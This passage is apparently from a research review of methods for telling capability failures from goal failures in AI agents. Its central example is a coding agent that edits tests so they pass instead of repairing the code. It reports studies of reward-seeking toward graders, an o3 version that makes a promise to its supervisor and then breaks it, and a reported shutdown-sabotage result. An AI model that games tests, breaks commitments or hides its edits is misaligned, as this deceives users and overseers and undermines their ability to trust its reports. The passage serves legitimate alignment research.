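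belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

As an invented example, suppose the probe gives an 80% probability that the agent is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B.

| Move | Value if in A (80%) | Value if in B (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2, so it has acted against its own decoded belief. If the probabilities are instead 20% for A and 80% for B, moving up is worth 1.0 and moving right 5.2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of zero. If it is really in cell A, moving right is still a mistake, but the cause is a wrong belief rather than a failure to act on a correct one.

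The model's moves were more consistent with its decoded belief when it could reason first. Over all 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, the decoded belief became less precise after the reasoning. In situations the probes had not seen in training, they identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

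The gap depends on the accuracy of both estimates. A probe that gets the agent's position wrong can make a sensible move look inconsistent. The estimated values are also uncertain. In new situations, they predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

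Applying this to the coding agent would require a probe for whether the user wants the code repaired or the test changed, trained on episodes where the right answer is known. It would also require an estimate of how much the agent values each outcome, which is difficult because an agent that edits tests regardless of what the user wants will appear to value passing tests. The edit would then look consistent with the agent's belief, and the gap would be small even if the agent fully represented the user's wish.

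### A probe and an output that measure different things

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an unusually large difference between what a probe could detect in a model's activations and what the model wrote. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases or messages. Physicians had labelled 144 as hazardous, meaning the patient needed urgent attention or faced another serious risk, and 256 as harmless. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A probe trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

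The probe's AUROC and the model's 45.1% measure different things, although Basu and colleagues subtract one from the other and describe the result as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The AUROC measures only how well the probe's scores rank hazardous cases above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold for flagging a case. The 45.1% is the share of hazards the model actually caught, which also depends on how readily it flags cases. A model that flagged every patient would catch 100% of hazards even if it couldn't tell hazardous cases from harmless ones.

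A fairer comparison allows both the same number of false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases, or 15.6%. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of hazards caught, *h*, against the rate of false alarms. That curve never falls, so it can be no higher than *h* up to the 15.6% mark and no higher than 1 after it. This gives

0.982 ≤ 0.156 × *h* + 0.844, so *h* ≥ 0.88

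If the probe had raised as many false alarms as the model, it would have caught at least about 88% of the hazards. So the difference from 45.1% is real, even though the subtraction is invalid.

The study's scoring method may also make the difference look larger than it is. The researchers counted an answer as flagging a hazard if it contained certain keywords, which missed some third-person warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A refined count raised the model's score from 45.1% to 72.9%, though a more generous count could also increase false alarms.

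The hazardous and harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell these two kinds of text apart would catch 92% of the hazards and correctly clear 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 83%. The study's probe did better, so it must have used other information too, but part of its score could come from writing style.

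### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe shows only that a classifier can extract information from the activations, and the model may not use that information. Language models process all the text in their context, which leaves many traces that have no effect on the next action. If a user asks an agent to "fix the bug", a probe might well detect this request in the activations just before the edit because the agent has processed those words. The agent's choice of edit could still depend entirely on the error message.

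The classifier may also infer part of the answer itself. It learns from labelled examples which combinations of activations indicate a hazard, but later parts of the model may not combine them in the same way. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent, because the model may represent it in a form that the classifier can't detect.

Researchers can test more directly whether an agent uses its representation of the user's wish by changing its activations, as in Lindsey's intervention, and checking whether its action changes. Replacing the request with "xxxx" also tests whether the agent depends on it, but removes it from the text the agent can read. Changing the activations could leave the request in the text and alter only how the agent represents the user's wish at one point in the episode.

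Basu and colleagues tried several interventions on cases where the model had missed a hazard. They found 3,695 internal features statistically associated with hazardous cases, and set the 20 most relevant to the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught. No answer changed from a miss to a detection or vice versa. In another experiment, they computed the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards and added it to the model's activations while it answered. At ordinary strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 misses and spoiled 5 of the 65 correct detections, about the same as adding a random change. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 detections.

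Okcu and colleagues had similar difficulty changing their agent's moves. They could read from the activations how decided the model was, but pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the whole internal state for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text worked much better. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that belonged to that reasoning and 13 to 17% to its original move.

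Okcu and colleagues warn that these failures don't prove the models didn't use the information. The same information may exist in several layers, so changing one makes no difference, or the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the representation. A successful intervention is more informative, as long as a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

What an intervention on the agent's representation of the user's wish shows also depends on what the agent did. Suppose the agent fixed the bug, and researchers rerun the decision with that representation altered towards wanting the test changed. If the agent now edits the test, the representation contributed to the original fix. If the agent had edited the test instead, researchers would have to strengthen the representation that the user wants the bug fixed. If the agent then fixes the bug, a stronger representation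 would have been enough to prevent the edit. But the intervention may have worked like a reminder, so its success would not show that the agent had taken the user's wish into account when it originally edited the test.

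## Combining the answers to classify a failure

A correct answer in one place leaves several explanations open, but asking the same question in several places can rule some of them out. The question has to make sense both before and after the agent acts. For the coding agent, "Does the user want the expected value in this test changed?" works in all four of these places:

| Place | What the model has in context | Where the edit appears |
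|---|---|---|
| Request-only query | The user's request, in a new conversation | Nowhere |
| Transcript query | The whole episode, pasted into a user's turn in a new conversation | In the user's turn |
| Mid-episode question | The episode up to just before the edit | Nowhere |
| Follow-up question | The whole episode | In the model's own turn |

The request-only query and the transcript query are both fresh queries. If the software drops the agent's reasoning before a follow-up question, the experimenter should leave it out of the pasted transcript too, so that the original conversation and the transcript query contain the same words.

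### What a difference between two answers means

If the model answers correctly from the request alone but wrongly mid-episode, something in the context before the edit is interfering with its answer. The opposite result suggests that the earlier turns contained necessary information missing from the request, such as a clarification from the user.

Only the edit and what came after it are added to the conversation between the mid-episode question and the follow-up question. If the model answers the follow-up question better, it has probably benefited from hindsight. If it answers worse, it may be sticking to its choice or judging its own work leniently.

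The transcript query contains the same account of the episode as the follow-up question, but presents it as someone else's rather than the model's own. A more lenient answer to the follow-up question therefore suggests self-attribution bias. A more accurate one might mean that the model is drawing on activations from the original run, but the transcript answer might also be worse because a long transcript pasted into one message is an unusual input.

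Comparing the request-only query with the transcript query shows how the episode affects the model as an outside reader. Suppose a comment in the code wrongly says that the expected value is out of date. If the comment also misleads the model when it reads the pasted transcript, being in the middle of the work didn't cause the mistake. The experimenter should also test this with a transcript that stops just before the edit.

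### Controls for the question itself

A model that answers "no" whenever it is asked if the user wanted a test edited would seem to understand the user in every episode where the edit was wrong. The experimenter therefore needs matched episodes where the same edit was right because the user had said that the expected value was out of date. Episodes in which the agent repaired the program are easier to collect, but a model could distinguish them from the bad ones with a rule such as "editing tests is wrong", without considering what this user wanted.

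Models sometimes make false admissions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a confession from a control model with no implanted hidden behaviour. The model confessed to specific, incriminating goals about maximizing engagement and data, but the details came largely from the question. Cooney and colleagues used matched questions as a similar control. They asked models that secretly assumed the user was a particular gender whether they knew the user's gender, and whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, about which the models had no secret.

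The wording should not suggest a fault. The question about the expected value mentions neither the model nor a mistake, but "no" still implies a mistake after a bad edit, so a general tendency to say "yes" would look like denial. Asking half the time whether the user would want the value left alone makes "yes" the answer that implies a mistake. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, recommends testing such reversed wordings because language models used as judges can respond differently to logically equivalent prompts.

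Asking a model about itself adds another distortion. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour from a description of a situation. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04 on average) and understated harmful behaviour. Asking about a generic assistant removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16, but the study suggests that the remaining predictive accuracy reflects knowledge of AI assistants in general.

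An experimenter can test why an agent judges its own edits leniently by putting another model's edit in the agent's turn, as Khullar and colleagues did with patches. If the agent judges that edit as leniently as its own, the placement alone explains the leniency.

Finally, the experimenter has to repeat the question both within an episode and across episodes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates why with an invented model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt. It could then lose abilities, solving six tasks every time and the other four never, or become unreliable, still able to solve nine but none of them on all four attempts. Likewise, a model that answers a mid-episode question correctly 60% of the time may always know what the user wants in six episodes out of ten, or may know about 60% of the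 time in every episode.

### How much to subtract

Suppose an experimenter asks the follow-up question in 100 bad episodes and 100 matched good episodes, where the user did want the edit. The model says the edit is not what the user wanted in 80 of the bad episodes and 30 of the good ones, so 80% probably overstates its recognition rate.

The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 38 to 62. It would be zero for a model that gave the same mixture of answers in both kinds of episode. The model was right in 80% of bad episodes and 70% of good ones, so its average accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

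One can also estimate how often the model recognizes a bad edit. Assume that it either recognizes the edit as unwanted or, failing that, says "no" as often as it does in good episodes. If *r* is the share it recognizes, then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.30 = 0.80, so *r* = 0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.71

On this assumption, the model recognizes about 71% of the bad edits, and its other 9 "no" answers are correct only by coincidence. The assumption may be wrong, because whatever makes the model say "no" in good episodes may have a stronger or weaker effect in bad ones.

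The chance that a "no" refers to a bad edit also depends on how common bad edits are. If half of all edits are bad, 80 of every 110 "no" answers, or 73%, refer to bad edits. If only a tenth are bad, the share falls to 23%, because good edits are then so much more common that they produce most of the "no" answers.

### The coding agent in four places

False admissions have to be subtracted separately in each place, because their rate may differ. The next table gives invented results for the coding agent, including the follow-up figures just used.

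| Place | "No" in 100 bad episodes | "No" in 100 good episodes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-only query | 97 | 5 | 92 |
| Transcript query | 92 | 12 | 80 |
| Mid-episode question | 78 | 8 | 70 |
| Follow-up question | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The agent did about as well on the bad episodes after the edit (80) as before it (78), but the good episodes show that it had become worse at telling the two kinds of user apart. The transcript query helps explain this. When the same episodes appeared in a user's turn, the agent criticized more of the bad edits and fewer of the good ones. Its leniency towards the bad edits in the original conversation is consistent with self-attribution bias. It may have criticized more of the good edits there because a question asked straight after the work can sound like a complaint.

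The fall from 92 on the request-only query to 70 on the mid-episode question matters most for classifying the failures. It suggests that just before the edit, the agent could usually have said what the user wanted, but in some episodes the earlier material prevented it from doing so.

To classify the edit in the opening example, the experimenter needs repeated answers from that episode. Suppose the experimenter stops 20 copies of the episode just before the edit, and the model answers "no" in 19 of them. The mid-episode false alarm rate is only 8%, so a general tendency to say "no" is unlikely to explain this result, and the knowledge was accessible. If the model answers "no" in only 3 of the 20 copies, the knowledge probably wasn't accessible, at least in response to this question.

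Asking in any of the four places only produces answers, so finding out whether the agent used the knowledge requires a different measurement. The experimenter can rerun the episode from the same point with the request changed, as Liu and colleagues did with their household tasks. If the agent changes the expected value in 60 of 100 runs when the user wants the program fixed, and in 62 of 100 when the user wants the value updated, the user's wish makes little or no difference. If the counts are 20 and 95, the wish makes a large difference, even though the agent still sometimes goes against it.

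### Four patterns of answers

The classifications below assume that the agent could also have repaired the program. One can check this by rerunning copies of the task in which the agent has no permission to change the test file.

| Request-only query | Mid-episode question | Evidence about the action | What the pattern supports | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | The model lacks the understanding | Capability failure |
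| Right | Wrong | Supplying the user's wish may change the action | The understanding was not accessible in the episode | Disputed |
| Right | Right | The action stays the same when the user's wish changes | The knowledge was accessible but not used | Goal failure |
| Right | Right | The agent weighs the wish and acts against it, or hides the edit only from users who would object | The knowledge was used and overridden | Goal failure, with the strongest evidence |

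A wrong answer to the request-only query can also mean that the request was ambiguous or that the user explained it later. Identifying the first pattern therefore requires testing several wordings and using a transcript query to check whether the rest of the episode would have helped. If people also disagree about what the user wanted, the experimenter has no right answer to score the model against.

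In the third pattern, the agent may never have considered the user. This is still a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, but they call it goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct. If the training rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, the designers specified the wrong objective, and the failure is specification gaming.

The fourth pattern is hard to establish from answers alone, because an agent that never considered what the user wanted can give the same answers as one that did and went ahead anyway. Reasoning written before the edit is the most direct evidence. Concealment is also evidence. If the agent describes its edit openly to users who wanted it and vaguely to users who didn't, then what the user wanted has influenced the report, though the agent may have considered it only when writing the report.

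The follow-up question isn't in the table because its answer can fit any of the four patterns. An agent that lacked access before the edit may recognize the problem afterwards, and one that had access may deny the problem because it judges its own work leniently.

### Is the second pattern a capability failure?

Suppose the agent correctly says what the user wanted when shown only the request, but says mid-episode that the user wants the expected value changed. The case for calling this a capability failure relies on Shah and colleagues' requirement that the model be capable in the setting where it fails. A direct question gives the agent about as much prompting as possible without supplying the answer, so an agent that still can't say what the user wants could hardly have acted on it.

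The method in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, supports this reading. It tests a model on a task twice, first unaided and then with the correct results of the steps the task depends on. In the coding example, one such step is working out what the user wants. If the agent repairs the program once someone tells it what the user wants, it was able to make the repair but failed to work out the user's wish.

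On the other side, the Codex paper's definition accepts latent capacity, and the request-only query has shown that the model has it. Barnes's proposed signs of obvious misalignment also include a wrong answer from a model that can be shown to know the right one in another context. The agent competently finds the test, changes the right line and makes everything pass, so its behaviour still has an aim and doesn't look like a breakdown. Shah and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues' earlier definition requires only goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward, and not that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. By that definition, the second pattern could be goal misgeneralization.

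Lie-detection researchers disagree in the same way. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier studies count it as a lie even if the model holds the contrary belief only in another context.

A model's goals can also affect what it reports knowing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then trained it on documents containing the invented claims that EU law prefers Python lists to be written in a compact form called a list comprehension and that OpenAI's leadership prefers an explicit loop. The model was right 99% of the time when asked what the leadership preferred, but 31% of the time when asked about EU law. In 33% of its answers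 about EU law, it had the two preferences the wrong way round. In another 18%, it recalled both correctly but reasoned about what the leadership would want and gave the leadership's preference as the answer.

Another copy trained on the EU documents alone answered correctly every time, so the model could learn the fact. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model's inclinations were distorting its answers. This is convincing for the 18%. The 33% could be ordinary confusion between two similar facts, although confusion alone would not explain why the model was almost never wrong about the leadership. Similarly, a coding agent determined to pass tests might say mid-episode that the user wants the expected value changed, and that goal would have caused the wrong answer.

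Reminding the agent what the user wanted just before the edit can settle some cases. If the agent still changes the test, lack of access to the user's wish can't fully explain the failure, and the case for a goal failure is strong. If it repairs the program, the result fits a capability failure, but the reminder could also have swayed an agent that was ignoring the user. If the classification is still disputed, "could not state the user's wish at this point in the episode" is a more useful description than either label, because a developer who reads it will know to look at the context.

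### What counts as the wanted output

All these classifications rely on comparing what the user wants (A) with what the model produced (B). A commenter on Barnes's call for research argued that the definition fails under any reading of A and B.

If A and B are particular outputs, then A might be one exact repair that the user preferred when shown both. The model must then be able to write that repair character for character and to recognize when the user wants exactly that repair. This reading of the definition is far too narrow because it excludes a model that could have written a different but equally good repair.

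If A and B are properties, such as working code and buggy code, users prefer A when all else is equal, but they also want other things, such as short, clear and fast code. A model that falls short on one property may have been trying to do well on another. The commenter concluded that one can't call the model misaligned without knowing that it could have better satisfied the user's wishes as a whole and that it understood how the user would balance them.

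One respondent agreed that the definition needs an "all else being equal" condition but expected it to change few conclusions in practice. Ideally, A would be the answer the user judges best and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories are easier to study. The respondent also pointed out that even a random classifier gets some cases right, so anyone who picks single examples can make a model seem able to tell users' wishes apart.

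Matched episodes deal with the statistical problem, because a random classifier outputs "no" equally often in good and bad ones, but they only partly deal with the problem of many wishes. The experimenter can ask the model to compare two specific changes that differ in little except whether they repair the program. The coding agent is also an easy case, since an edited test gives the user almost none of the benefit of a bug fix. An agent that fixes the bug by removing a rarely used feature is harder to classify. It may correctly identify that the user wants both a working program and the feature, but still be wrong about which matters more.

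### Putting the knowledge there beforehand

Researchers can give a model the knowledge themselves instead of asking it what it knew. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues describe a method for finding out whether a model serves its users and developers or the grader, the automated process that scores its work during training.

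1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, as though the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. Compare how often each copy uses a given style.

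The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model's answers favor the grader. On list comprehensions, the gap was 29 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 83 for a version whose training by Redwood Research had led it to hack tests.

The preferences have to conflict. In early experiments with only one stated preference, models tended to assume the party they served wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

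They also applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version broke the promise in 87% of runs. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise in 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. One run of the late version is a clear case of a model considering what it knew and overriding it. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

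The method avoids much of the difficulty with asking questions. The researchers instilled the belief before the task, so they don't have to infer it from a later answer. The prompt contains no question that could remind the model of the user, and the model has no finished action to excuse. Because the two copies differ in what they learned, a difference in their behaviour is also evidence that the belief influenced the action.

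But the researchers still can't assume that the model could access the belief during the task. In their early experiments, models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly but often failed to recall it on tasks. Recall stayed low in some environments even after the researchers changed the training to make the belief more prominent. The same gap between a fresh query and an episode appears here with knowledge the researchers had planted themselves.

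The meaning of a grader gap also depends on which preferences the model recalls without being asked. When the o3 versions mentioned anyone's preferences in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's, although they could usually state the other party's when asked. A model that recalls only the grader's preferences isn't choosing the grader over the user in the same sense as one that recalls both. It may be showing the third pattern, or even the second.

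The results come from trained copies on mostly short programming tasks, and the trend within o3 comes from a single training run. They can provide evidence that a model tends to serve the grader, which makes a goal failure more plausible when it later edits a test, but they can't establish what the model knew in that episode.

### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that researchers often confuse. A behavioural claim describes what a model does and how often. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably has some effect in realistic use. A causal claim explains why the behaviour happens, and it requires an intervention and tests of other explanations. They argue that statements about intent need causal evidence, and that researchers without it should make a weaker claim.

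For the coding agent, "it edits tests in 60% of runs and usually admits afterwards that the user didn't want this" is a behavioural claim. "Its edits lead users to release faulty programs" is a functional claim and needs evidence about users. "It edited the test although it knew better" is a causal claim, because it rules out ignorance as the reason. Comparing the answers from the four places supports some limited causal claims, since changing the context is an intervention. For example, it can show that the material before the edit keeps the model from answering correctly. Explaining why the agent edited the test requires interventions that change the action, such as changing the request or instilling a belief.

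Gupta and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong without such care. One study reported that models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looks like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also scored the same set of responses with different judge models and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Results from the four-place comparison could vary in the same way if a language model decides which answers count as admissions.

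Under their checklist, researchers write down two to five other explanations before they start and report which remain plausible at the end. For the coding agent, the list might include an ambiguous request, a belief that the test was out of date, a context that hid the request, and an instruction that seemed to prioritize passing tests.

Some critics of such standards argue that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is severe, and that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and other safeguards, as long as nobody describes uncertain findings as settled. For example, a developer whose agents edit tests can take away their permission to change test files before knowing which of the four patterns is responsible.
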